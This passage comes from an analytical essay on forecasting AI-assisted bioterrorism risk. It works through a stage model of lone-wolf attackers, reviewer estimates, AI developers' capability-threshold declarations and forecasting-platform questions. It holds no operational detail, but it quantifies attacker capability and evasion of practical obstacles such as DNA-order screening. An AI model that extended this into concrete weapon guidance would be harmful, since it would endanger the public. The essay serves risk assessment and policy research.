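- O is the share of those who would also get past the practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police.
- R is the share who would try in a given year.
- E is the chance that a release grows into an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths.
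- D is the number of deaths if it does.

Without D, the formula gives the expected number of epidemics a year, which at such low values is almost the same as the probability of an epidemic that year. Righetti runs the calculation for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, for science and engineering graduates, and for everyone else, then adds the results.

Some inputs come mostly from records. American universities award about 3,000 relevant biology doctorates a year, which Righetti scaled up to estimate that 150,000 people worldwide have both the training and the money. Other inputs, such as how often science graduates would try, are closer to guesses. Righetti looked for past plotters who might have chosen an epidemic virus if they could have made one, which gave about 0.01 attempts per million people a year. He also considered how often Americans try to kill their president, which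 gave about 0.1. He settled on 0.03, roughly the geometric mean of the two.

He estimates the chance of an epidemic by multiplying a 40% chance that known designs could cause one, a 50% chance that the attacker picks the right design and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The product is 16%, which he rounds to 20%. He published less about this stage than about the others because the details could help an attacker.

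### Running the numbers

In Righetti's summary table, the figures for O are the share of people who would not be stopped, although he labels them as the percentage who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped". He gives 67% for people with doctorates and 26% for the other two groups (33% in his executive summary). His detailed table for this parameter gives nearly the same figures, 65% and 26%, as success rates. The summary table's label would also imply that trained biologists fail at this stage more than twice as often as amateurs, whereas he expects biologists to have a more convincing reason for running a laboratory.

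| | Biology doctorates | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus (L) | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Would not be stopped (O) | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| People who could do both | 20,100 | 52,000 | 52,000 |
| Attempts per million of them a year (R) | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Expected releases a year | 0.0060 | 0.0016 | 0.0005 |

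The bottom row adds up to 0.0081 releases a year. Multiplying by the 20% chance of an epidemic gives 0.16% a year, close to the 0.15% that Righetti gets from a computer simulation that uses ranges instead of single values.

Taking the label literally gives 0.18%, which is close enough to the correct total that checking it wouldn't reveal the mistake. The literal reading halves the risk from biologists and almost triples the risk from everybody else, and these errors nearly cancel. They no longer cancel once AI makes the less trained groups more capable. In that scenario, described next, the literal reading gives 2.7% a year instead of 1.1%.

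### Crossing two AI thresholds

Righetti's higher estimate applies if AI passes two capability thresholds. In a randomized trial, AI must enable an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza within three months. AI must also help graduates write an attack plan that a panel of judges scores at 7 out of 9. Teams with only the internet averaged 3.5 in RAND's earlier study.

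The laboratory threshold is more precise than most, but a trial could easily produce the wrong result. Righetti specifies 100 participants, some with the best current AI and the rest with AI no better than that of 2023. If organisers split them evenly and the true success rates were 11% and 1%, the trial would show a gap of at least ten percentage points only about 57% of the time. A question using this threshold would need a larger trial or a rule for results that fall just short. The 2025 laboratory trial doesn't resolve the question, since most of its participants were still undergraduates and worked for only eight weeks.

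If AI passes both thresholds, Righetti raises L from 20% to 40% for people with doctorates, from 1% to 11% for science graduates and from 0.1% to 1% for everyone else. He also doubles how often the two less trained groups try, reasoning that more people would try if they expected to succeed. The three groups then account for 0.012, 0.034 and 0.010 releases a year, which implies a 1.1% annual chance of an epidemic. His simulation gives 1.05%, which he rounds to 1.0% in his abstract.

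On these figures, people with doctorates account for about three-quarters of today's risk but only a fifth of the risk in the AI scenario, where science graduates account for 60%. Righetti's count of people capable of an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only sevenfold because most of the newly capable people are in groups that rarely attempt attacks.

Much of the increase comes from the assumption that AI would lead to more attempts, which no laboratory trial could test. If AI made people more capable but no more willing, the risk would reach about 0.7% instead of 1.1%.

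We also cannot tell from Righetti's figures how much the planning threshold matters, because he leaves O unchanged. He assumes that AI's help with planning would roughly offset the lower natural ability of the people it newly enabled to make a virus. O should therefore fall if AI passed only the laboratory threshold, but he gives no estimate for that case.

In another scenario, AI also helps find a new virus that could cause an outbreak like Covid-19. Righetti puts the annual risk of an epidemic at 1.3%, only slightly higher than before, but expected deaths more than triple to 52,000 a year, mainly because he raises the average death toll from 2.5 million to 10 million.

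### Whose estimates are whose

In March and April 2025, six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model. Righetti deliberately chose experts who had disagreed in print, and the Forecasting Research Institute recommended the superforecasters without telling him their views. Each reviewer gave a range for every parameter, saw the model's result for those ranges, and then gave an overall estimate, which could differ from that result. The brackets below show 90% intervals. For reviewers, each interval runs from the median of their low ends to the median of their high ends.

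| Whose estimate | Annual risk now | Annual risk if AI passes both thresholds | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti, full report | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 2,000, rising to 14,000 |
| All 11 reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 2,000, rising to 8,000 |
| The six experts alone | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) | 5,000, rising to 7,000 |
| Righetti, web summary | 0.1% | 0.6% | About 10,000 from AI |

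In the web summary, Righetti presents the rise from 0.1% to 0.6% as his own conclusion, but in the full report those figures are the reviewers' medians. His own estimate is a rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, so those are the figures to quote as his. The web summary also gives 10,000 deaths and $120 billion in damages, which match neither set of estimates in the full report. There, he attributes 12,000 extra deaths and about $100 billion in damages to AI, while the reviewers' medians imply 6,000 extra deaths. The web figures may come from an earlier draft.

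The reviewers' agreement supports the model less than it seems to, because they read a draft with Righetti's reasoning and estimates before giving their own, which he acknowledges could have anchored them. He also asked for quick guesses before they read the evidence for each parameter, and comparing those with their final answers would help show how much his estimates influenced them. Individual reviewers still disagreed widely, and in several cases one reviewer's entire 90% range for a parameter lay outside another's.

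Splitting the forecast into stages shows where people disagree. The median expert thought that AI would raise the number of capable people to 350,000, about a third of Righetti's figure. Three reviewers thought it was too speculative to raise the number of attempts. These differences could explain why the reviewers' estimates of the risk in the AI scenario are lower than his. If he had asked only for the final probability, we wouldn't know why theirs was lower.

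Reviewers also gave opposite arguments about the same input. Several thought that people with technical degrees were less likely to become terrorists, partly because they tend to be better off, while a couple argued that they were more likely. It is easier to look for evidence on that question than on a disagreement between 0.6% and 1.0%.

### Medians and means

If an epidemic has a 0.15% annual chance and kills 2.5 million people on average, expected deaths should be 3,750 a year, but Righetti reports 2,000. The figures differ because 2.5 million is a mean, which a few enormous epidemics raise, while 2,000 is the median of his simulation results. For the same reason, dividing his 12,000 extra deaths by the extra risk gave only 1.4 million deaths per epidemic in the earlier calculation.

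A government comparing a safeguard's cost with the lives it would save needs the mean, not the median. If the simulation results follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, Righetti's intervals imply means about four times his medians, or roughly 8,000 deaths a year now and 58,000 with AI. AI would then add 50,000 expected deaths a year rather than 12,000, and the damages would exceed $400 billion. This rough calculation suggests that his headline figure understates the expected harm implied by his own assumptions.

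Medians from a group don't multiply properly either. The six experts' median risk triples when AI passes the thresholds, but their median for expected deaths rises by only 40%. Together, these figures would mean that AI-assisted epidemics kill less than half as many people as others, which probably none of the experts believes. As with the share of risk due to AI, organisers should do the calculation for each person before taking the median.

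### Stages that depend on each other

Multiplying success rates works only if each rate applies to the people who passed the earlier stages. Suppose half of would-be attackers are careful and have a 40% chance of passing each of two stages, and the other half are careless and have a 2% chance at each. The average success rate at each stage is 21%, and multiplying the averages gives 4.4%. But 8% of attackers would pass both stages, because nearly everyone who reaches the second stage is careful.

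Righetti tried to correct for this problem. He estimated that about 20% of novices in general would get past the practical obstacles, and wrote that he raised this to 50% for those skilled enough to have made a virus. However, his calculation uses 26%, the geometric mean of the ends of his 10–70% range. Using 50% would barely change today's risk, which would be 0.2%, but would raise the risk in the AI scenario from 1.1% to 2.0%.

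Reviewers also had trouble with the correction. One said the two success rates are "too intertwined" to estimate one given the other. Another argued that someone good at science may be terrible at keeping a secret, which would reduce the need for a correction.

Righetti also warned reviewers about the "multiple-stage fallacy", the tendency of a forecast with many stages to come out too low. People may forget that later stages involve only those who passed the earlier ones, and they hesitate to give any single stage a probability close to 100%. In one rough check, he treats the practical obstacles as four independent steps, each with a 70% chance of success, which gives an overall chance of 24%. If someone split each step in two, each half would need a chance of about 84% to keep the same overall figure. A cautious forecaster who gave each half 80% would get 17% for the same attack.

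### Routes that nobody listed

A stage model only covers the routes that its author includes. Righetti leaves out states, larger terrorist groups, accidents and diseases that don't spread between people. He also assumes that attackers make the virus themselves, which excludes theft from a laboratory. He therefore suggests treating his result as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI systems that reach his thresholds. But he also leaves out new safeguards, so the result is a lower bound only if governments and developers add none and his estimate for lone wolves is not too high.

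Forecasts of a total risk can fit badly with forecasts of its parts. Williams notes that in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts expected more deaths from pathogens than superforecasters did, but the two groups gave fairly similar answers about particular routes, such as leaks and weapons. This may be because people hadn't connected the two sets of answers, or because the experts had unlisted routes in mind.

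An organiser who had asked only about the routes might have concluded that the two groups were about equally worried. It is better to ask for the total, a figure for each route and a figure for "any other route", then show people the sum and let them revise whichever answer they trust least. A large figure for "any other route" would mean that the list was incomplete.

### Which stages anyone can observe

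A stage is easier to forecast well if someone can eventually check the answer. The table shows what researchers or officials could observe about each parameter. It also shows the ratio of the top to the bottom of Righetti's 90% range for science graduates, as a measure of his uncertainty.

| Parameter | Top of range ÷ bottom | What someone could observe |
|---|---|---|
| People (A) | 4 | Records of degrees and wealth |
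| Technical success (L) | 40 | Randomized trials with a harmless virus |
| Not being stopped (O) | 7 | Authorised tests of particular safeguards |
| Attempts (R) | 100 | Arrests and prosecutions, which miss many cases |
| Spread into an epidemic (E) | 4 | Nothing direct without a release |
| Deaths (D) | 100 | Natural epidemics, as a stand-in |

Outsiders can hardly observe the two parameters with the widest ranges, attempts and deaths. For science graduates, these two account for about two-thirds of the total uncertainty, measured as variance on a logarithmic scale. Perfect knowledge of A, L and O would remove only about 30%.

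Public records of attempts may be badly incomplete. Righetti counts about eight public ricin incidents in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years, but some specialists told him that more than ten people a year intend to use it. Intelligence agencies may know more, so they might be able to answer a question about attempts that no one else could.

There is plenty of data on deaths from natural epidemics, but the average depends on how researchers treat the worst ones. Most of the estimates Righetti compares give an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers this to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

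Part of O is a good subject for a forecasting question, because governments can test whether companies that sell custom-made DNA refuse suspicious orders:

> In the first qualifying test that a national government publishes by the end of 2028, will more than 25% of the DNA suppliers tested ship an order they should have refused? A test qualifies if authorised testers send harmless test orders to at least 30 suppliers and the government specified in advance which orders suppliers should refuse. The organisers will resolve the question using the published report, or cancel it if no government publishes a qualifying test by the deadline.

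A result of 25% would not mean that 25% of attackers get past this obstacle, since one careless supplier might be enough, and an attacker could still fail elsewhere. Forecasters would have to say beforehand how each result would change their estimate of O. If a good result led a forecaster to halve O for the two less trained groups, today's estimated risk would fall only from 0.16% to 0.14%, but the estimated risk in the AI scenario would fall from 1.1% to 0.7%. The test is therefore much more informative about future risk than about present risk.

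### Choosing questions by how much they would change the forecast

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a method for finding good subquestions. A conditional tree starts from the event of interest and branches into earlier events that would make it more or less likely. An event belongs in the tree if learning whether it had happened would change the forecast, so the tree, unlike Righetti's model, doesn't have to include every stage of a route.

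The researchers applied the method to the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each person gave a probability of extinction, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change that probability. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if the event did or did not happen.

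McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by "value of information", which depends on how far a forecaster expects the answer to move her estimate. A simple version multiplies the size of the change after each answer by the chance of that answer:

expected change = P(yes) × |change if yes| + P(no) × |change if no|.

A forecaster might put the annual risk of an epidemic at 0.3%. She thinks there is a 20% chance that a laboratory trial will find a large uplift, which would raise her estimate to 0.7%, while any other result would lower it to 0.2%. The expected size of the change is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.16 percentage points. She also thinks there is a 1% chance that police will uncover an advanced plot to release a virus, which would raise her estimate to 5%. If they don't, her estimate would fall to about 0.25%, so the expected size of the change is about 0.09 percentage points. Discovering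 a plot would raise her estimate far more, but the trial is the better question because it is much more likely to find a large uplift than police are to uncover a plot.

Choosing questions by this method worked better than choosing them by popularity. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions that resolve by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average (P = 0.025). For later dates, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison is a little unfair to the platforms, because their users often choose questions that are interesting in themselves rather than useful as clues to something else.

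Even the best question, on whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response, was only modestly informative, scoring 6.3% of the maximum possible value. The best platform question scored 0.28%. The events that would change people's minds most tended to be smaller versions of the catastrophe. For bioterrorism, the equivalent might be a failed or contained attack, and nobody would want to wait for one before updating their forecast.

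How informative a question seems also depends on who rates it. Superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm from AI, whereas the experts also valued questions about whether developers could make advanced AI systems reliably follow human intentions. The rankings are uncertain because only eight people rated most of the questions, often very quickly. The experts were also highly worried about AI and the superforecasters fairly sceptical, so the study can't show whether expertise or level of concern explains the difference.

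The method is expensive, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews that produce only one or two questions each. For bioterrorism, an organiser could start with the parameters on which Righetti's reviewers disagreed most, and ask each reviewer what observable result would bring their estimate closer to another reviewer's. The scores would still measure how far people expect to change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking whether forecasters actually change their minds, starting in 2030 when the first questions resolve.

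## Developer declarations and government findings as resolution sources

A question-writer who doesn't want to wait until 2030 can ask what an AI company will say about its next model. Developers publish a system card, a document describing tests and safeguards, with most major releases. These cards are public and dated, and the next one is usually only months away, so organisers can get an answer without a long wait or paying for a trial. In many cards, the developer also states whether the model has reached a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the company's own rules require extra safeguards.

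OpenAI (2023) set such thresholds in the first version of its Preparedness Framework. It planned to rate models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, one of which was CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats). Each model would get one score before safeguards and another after them, and OpenAI promised not to release a model whose second score was above medium.

### Whether OpenAI would report a "High"

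Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024) asked whether, by the end of 2025, OpenAI would report a system "as having a pre-mitigation score of High or higher on CBRN", meaning its score before safeguards. The question came from a survey that 421 people answered between November 2024 and January 2025, when OpenAI's highest CBRN rating was medium. The survey's median forecast was 30%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

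The Metaculus forecast was 40% when nine people had answered, and 10% at another time. With so few people, a couple of newcomers could change the figure a lot.

In June 2025, OpenAI's head of safety systems said he expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the high-risk level, Fortune (2025) reported. A forecaster who believed him should probably have given more than 40% to a "High" rating that year. But it was unclear whether such a rating would count, because OpenAI had changed its categories while the question was open. The table compares the original definition of "High" with the one in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April.

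| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Threats covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological |
| Whom the model must help | Anyone with basic training to create a threat, or an expert to develop a novel one | Anyone with a basic technical background to create a known threat |
| Comparison | Existing resources such as search engines, though only the lower levels say so | Tools available in 2021 |
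| What OpenAI reports | Scores before and after safeguards | Whether the model reaches High or Critical |

The new comparison makes a "yes" easier to reach as time passes, and even a model that added nothing to its predecessor could qualify. Suppose 4% of novices could make a given weapon with the tools of 2021, 8% with everything available today, and 12% with a new model. The new model would triple the 2021 success rate but raise today's by only half.

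Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) announced in May, in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, that their survey's CBRN question would resolve as ambiguous because OpenAI now tracked these risks differently. They had already resolved the questions on cybersecurity and model autonomy as yes, because OpenAI's models had reached those levels before April. By the end of the year they had resolved the CBRN question as yes too. Only the persuasion question went without an answer, because OpenAI had dropped that category. The yes on CBRN is the survey organisers' ruling. Metaculus marks its versions of the cybersecurity and autonomy questions as resolved yes, but its page for the CBRN question shows no resolution.

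The narrower category is not a good reason to reject a yes resolution. The old definition required a model to help beginners create only one kind of CBRN threat, so a "High" in biology would have counted. Dropping nuclear and radiological threats matters more for a no resolution, since a model that helped only with those could have been rated "High" on the old scale but not on the new one. The missing pre-mitigation score is a bigger problem, although OpenAI still tests versions of its models that hardly ever refuse, which is close to testing them before mitigation.

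The ruling made a large difference to people's scores. A 30% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.49 if the answer is yes, 0.09 if it is no, and no score if the organisers cancel the question. The survey's median forecasts for cybersecurity and autonomy, 60% and 65%, have an average score of 0.14. Adding the CBRN question with a yes answer raises the average to 0.26, which is nearly twice as bad.

Eli Lifland, one of the organisers, was in charge of these rulings and had also made forecasts. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, he explains that he kept his own leaderboard entry anonymous for that reason. There is no sign that he favoured himself, but someone still has to interpret a company's statement to resolve a question about it. This is true even when the definitions are frozen. The play-money market *Which High-risk threshold as defined by OpenAI will be reached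 first* used the definitions as of 19 December 2023 and still left its creator to judge when a model met them.

### What the companies declared

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The safeguards at Level 3, or ASL-3, make a model harder to steal and harder to misuse for catastrophic harm. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing these safeguards before it had a model that required them, and first applied them to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic wrote in the announcement that its policy allows it to "deploy a model under a higher standard than we are sure is needed".

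Anthropic had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 had definitively passed the threshold, according to a company statement quoted in a comment on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. *AI and Biological Risk* reports that in one trial, people with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as a control group. Anthropic considered that low enough to keep the risk acceptable, but too high to rule out that the model needed ASL-3.

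That essay also points out that a fivefold uplift would need a score of 125%, because the control group scored 25%, and infers that scores can go above 100%. If scores were capped at 100%, no model could show more than a fourfold uplift. Anyone writing a question that uses a company's multiplier as its threshold should therefore check that the test allows such a result.

OpenAI made its own declaration two months later, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* says that the company "decided to treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry. The card summarises the threshold for that level as being able to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, and says OpenAI does "not have definitive evidence" that the model could do so. Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI, wrote in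 a social media post quoted by Fortune (2025) that "we can't say for sure" that it could, but that releasing it without strong safeguards would have been deeply irresponsible. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card repeated the ChatGPT agent card's wording for the next major model.

News reports can lose this distinction. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) says in its text that the model "might" raise the risk, but the headline leaves out "might", so a resolver who relied on headlines would have recorded a finding that OpenAI did not make.

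"Cannot rule out" describes a company's evidence, not what its model can do. Suppose a developer rules out a capability only when it is at least 95% sure that the model lacks it. It then has to say "cannot rule out" whether the chance that the model has the capability is 6% or 90%. Weak tests make the phrase more likely, since a company that ran no tests could not rule out anything. If a new model answers every question on an easy test correctly, the company may no longer be able to rule out the capability and still have no new grounds to conclude that the model has it.

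OpenAI's later statements on cybersecurity show that companies can make the two claims separately. In August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named the model as the company's first at the Critical level. A question about when OpenAI would report a Critical model could have resolved on either date, depending on whether its writer had distinguished the two claims.

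By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones, and it placed its models at CB-1 but not CB-2. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it judged that the models had not crossed CB-2 but said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Based on this document, a question about reaching CB-2 would resolve no, while one about significant uplift to any attacker would resolve yes. The second question would be a poor guide to the lone-wolf risk that Righetti models, because his attackers are not well-resourced.

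### Forecasting a company's caution

When a company declares a threshold as a precaution, the probability of a declaration depends on the company's policy as well as on the model. Written out:

P(declared) = P(capable) × P(declared if capable) + P(not capable) × P(declared if not capable).

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that OpenAI will have a model by the end of the year that could really help novices make a biological weapon. If it does, she gives a 90% chance that the company will declare "High". If it doesn't, she still gives a 30% chance, because the company is cautious. Her forecast for a "High" declaration is therefore 36% (9% + 27%), and three-quarters of that comes from cases where the model lacks the ability.

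If OpenAI then declares "High", her probability that the model is capable should rise from 10% to 25%. If she also thinks this capability would raise the annual risk of an epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%, the declaration should move her overall estimate from 0.42% to 0.6%. Someone who took the declaration as proof would raise the estimate to 1.5%.

Epoch AI infers more from the yes resolution than OpenAI's 2025 wording for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 supports. In its review, Epoch says forecasters were wrong to doubt that models could give non-experts meaningful help, because a later model, GPT-5.2, "seems to have met this bar". But a precautionary rating is weak evidence that a model can give such help, and Active Site's laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no significant benefit for novices on its main measure. A respondent who said 30% because she expected little uplift may have been right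 about the uplift and wrong only about how OpenAI would respond to uncertainty.

Precaution can still be good policy. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, praised OpenAI for rating ChatGPT agent "High" without definitive evidence. Waiting for such evidence could mean waiting until somebody had misused the model. But a cautious company will declare some thresholds crossed too early, and forecasters can't use its declarations to measure danger unless they know how early they are.

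Companies also rate their own systems. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation that company leaders can reject. According to OpenAI's framework, the decision reflects "holistic judgment" as well as test scores, so someone who knew every score in advance couldn't be sure of the rating. Outsiders do some of the testing. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* records that SecureBio ran biological evaluations of that system, but OpenAI decided what the results meant.

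It isn't clear whether a company's interests favor a higher or lower rating. A "High" rating brings extra costs and may delay a release, but a company that rated a model too low and then saw someone misuse it would be in serious trouble. According to Epoch AI, some respondents had expected OpenAI to underreport, which may have been a small part of why their CBRN forecasts were too low.

Whether a company says a model "reached" a safety level or is being "treated as" that level can also affect whether its promises take effect. A reader commenting on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked whether Anthropic had technically avoided breaking an earlier commitment by only treating Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model. If a promise takes effect only when a model reaches a level, the company has a reason to say "treated as" instead. How the forecasting question resolves then depends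 partly on what else the company has promised.

A developer may make no declaration about a model it never releases to the public. OpenAI commits to publishing its results for major deployments, but allows itself to summarise or redact them. If it kept a dangerous model for internal use, a question about what OpenAI *reports* could resolve no even though the company knew the model was over the threshold. For a question about safeguards, forecasters would also have to predict rivals' behaviour, because the framework allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases an equally capable model without comparable protection.

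Long-running questions are the most likely to still be open when the definitions they rely on are replaced. Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system reached or surpassed* (2025) asks about level 4 on Anthropic's CBRN scale and stays open until 2036. The median forecast from its three forecasters was October 2027. But Anthropic replaced its whole policy in February 2026, according to its published change log. CB-2 looks like the closest successor to the old level 4, but Metaculus would have to decide whether it counts.

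Writing a question after a company has updated its categories helps only a little. Metaculus' *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved the* (2025) opened on 1 July 2025 and used OpenAI's new biological and chemical category. Its only forecaster expected a system to reach "High" in April 2026. OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent a precautionary "High" rating less than three weeks after the question opened. It is unclear whether a precautionary rating counts, because the question asks when a system "has achieved" the level.

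### What governments and international bodies have said

Government findings may be a better source than developers' declarations because government testers have no product to sell. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both evaluate advanced models, sometimes before release. Their public statements on biology mostly report how models performed in particular tests, which can resolve a narrow question but not a broad one.

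The UK institute's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, for instance, says that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a difficult virology task with AI models as with the internet alone. That finding would resolve a question about whether a government body will report that AI at least doubles novices' success at a written biology task. It wouldn't resolve whether novices could carry out the plan, and the laboratory trial suggests that the answer to that could be quite different.

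In November 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, and its UK counterpart published a joint test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test covered biological abilities and compared the model's scores with those of other models, but the institutes did not say whether the model could help a beginner make a weapon. An organiser could use the published results to resolve a question about a score. To resolve a question about dangerous uplift, the organiser would have to decide what score counts as dangerous, so the answer would depend on the organiser's judgement rather than the government's.

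The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts, says that several developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025 after they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. The report also says it is still hard to judge how much practical barriers hold attackers back. It confirms what the companies did but, like their own statements, does not establish that the models can provide this help.

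The international report does not independently confirm OpenAI's declaration, because on this point it describes decisions like OpenAI's. If a question required two declarations, as RAND's question about engineered outbreaks does, a resolver might still accept OpenAI's system card as one and the report as the other. Adding the UK institute as a third source would not completely solve the problem, since it also provides the report's secretariat. A two-source rule works only if each source has examined the model or run its own study.

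### Classification and silence

Governments may not publish everything they find. If an institute discovered that a model gave real help with a biological weapon, it might tell only the developer and its own government, because the details could help an attacker. A question that resolves no when nothing is published would then resolve no even though the institute had made the kind of finding the question was meant to detect.

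How much a no tells forecasters depends on how often an institute would publish. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is dangerous, and that the institute would say so publicly in only 20% of the cases where it is. If the deadline passes without a statement, her probability should fall to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) = 44%.

If the institute would publish in 90% of such cases, silence would reduce her probability to 9%. Organisers could therefore ask forecasters how likely the institute would be to publish a positive finding. It would be even better if the institute committed in advance to publishing an answer of yes, no or undecided, without details of its tests.

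Classification is a greater obstacle to resolving nuclear questions than biological ones. When OpenAI removed nuclear threats from its main categories, it explained that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. If a combined CBRN question resolves no on public information, that result is therefore much weaker evidence about the nuclear part than about the biological part, where researchers can at least publish trials with harmless organisms.

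Government actions are easier to observe than findings, but they pose the same wording problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a question about whether a government would restrict the release of an AI system. In 2026 the US government issued an export-control directive suspending foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Institute ruled that this didn't count, because its criteria required the directive to restrict the models' release and they had already been released. Anyone who had forecast strong government action would have been right in substance, but the directive did not resolve the question as yes.

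The arguments on that question were also mostly about policy, so two people could agree on how dangerous the models were and still disagree about the forecast. Forecasters who expected early restrictions pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model and to powers under the EU's AI Act that took effect in August 2026. Those who expected later restrictions argued that governments have less need to act when companies withhold models voluntarily, and usually regulate how people use a technology rather than whether a company may publish it.

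### Separating the finding from the precaution

Company statements remain useful if a question specifies what kind of statement it needs. One version might run:

> By the end of 2027, will OpenAI state that one of its models, tested without safeguards, can meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat? A statement that OpenAI cannot rule this out, or is applying safeguards as a precaution, does not count. The organisers will use a saved copy of OpenAI's definitions of 15 April 2025. If OpenAI has replaced them, three biosecurity specialists the organisers chose in advance will decide whether the new finding would have met the old definition. If OpenAI stops publishing such findings, the organisers will cancel the question.

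A second question could use the same rules but also accept a precautionary rating. The July 2025 declarations would have resolved this second question yes and left the first open. A forecaster who gives 70% to the second and 20% to the first expects OpenAI to act well before it has proof. Giving 70% to both would mean expecting the proof itself, which should worry people much more.

If a company stopped publishing because its results had become alarming, the last rule in the example would require the organisers to cancel the question when the answer mattered most. They can limit the damage by also asking forecasters in advance how likely a cancellation is and how it would change their estimate of the risk.

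## Questions on public forecasting platforms

Researchers chose the respondents for most of the forecasts described so far, but on a public platform anyone can answer, and sometimes anyone can write the question too. Metaculus users enter a probability and earn points for accuracy. The RAND Forecasting Initiative collected probabilities in much the same way to inform policy. On Manifold, people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, mostly with play money called mana. The share price serves as the forecast, so if a share that pays 100 mana costs 64, the forecast is 64%.

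### The Metaculus bioterror series

In June 2016 Metaculus opened a set of questions about pandemics and bioterrorism, including the one about a significant bioterror attack by 2020. In 2018 it repeated some of them with a deadline of 2025. The table gives the crowd's median forecasts for six questions from the two rounds.

| Event | Deadline | Forecasters | Forecast | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
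| Attack using a genetically engineered virus | 2020 | 81 | 32% | No |
| Terrorist group reportedly obtains a viable bioweapon sample | About 2019 | 91 | 29% | No |
| Reported theft of a potential bioterror agent in the US | 2020 | 101 | 15% | No |
| Bioterror attack against crops or livestock | 2020 | 155 | 5% | No |
| Significant bioterror attack | 2025 | 132 | 50% | Pending in October 2024 |
| Devastating bioterror attack | 2025 | 131 | 15% | Pending in October 2024 |

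The four "no" resolutions are only weak evidence that the crowd's forecasts were too high. Even if the forecasts were exactly right, there would be a 39% chance that none of the four events happened, assuming the events were independent.

A better reason for doubt is that the forecasts are hard to reconcile. The forecast in Metaculus' *Pandemic series* (2016) was 32% for an attack with an engineered virus, but the forecast on a companion question was only 29% for a terrorist group obtaining a sample of any bioweapon. These numbers don't strictly contradict each other, because the attack question may have allowed more time and other kinds of attacker, and a group could obtain a sample without anyone reporting it. But an attacker has to obtain a virus before using it, and an attack is so much harder than obtaining a sample that its probability should have been well below 29%. Different people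 also answered the two questions, and nothing on the site made them compare their answers.

The questions about samples and thefts also depended on news reports. Metaculus' question about a stolen agent required a "reported theft", so a secret theft would not have counted, but a false report might have.

In *Pandemic series*, the user Anthony asked two questions with a 2025 deadline. The median forecast was 50% for a "significant" attack and 15% for a "devastating" one. Almost the same number of people answered each question, so the change of adjective seems to account for most of the difference. At a constant risk over seven years, these forecasts equal about 9% and 2% a year. Both are high, since Second Thoughts found only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. On that record, both questions should resolve no unless "significant" includes attacks that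 kill nobody.

Metaculus gave the crowd a baseline score of 42.3 for its forecasts on the engineered virus. On that scale, always saying 50% scores zero and being certain of the right answer scores 100, so a positive score shows only that the crowd did better than someone who always said 50%. Someone who had said 1% throughout would have scored almost 99.

### Metaculus questions with later deadlines

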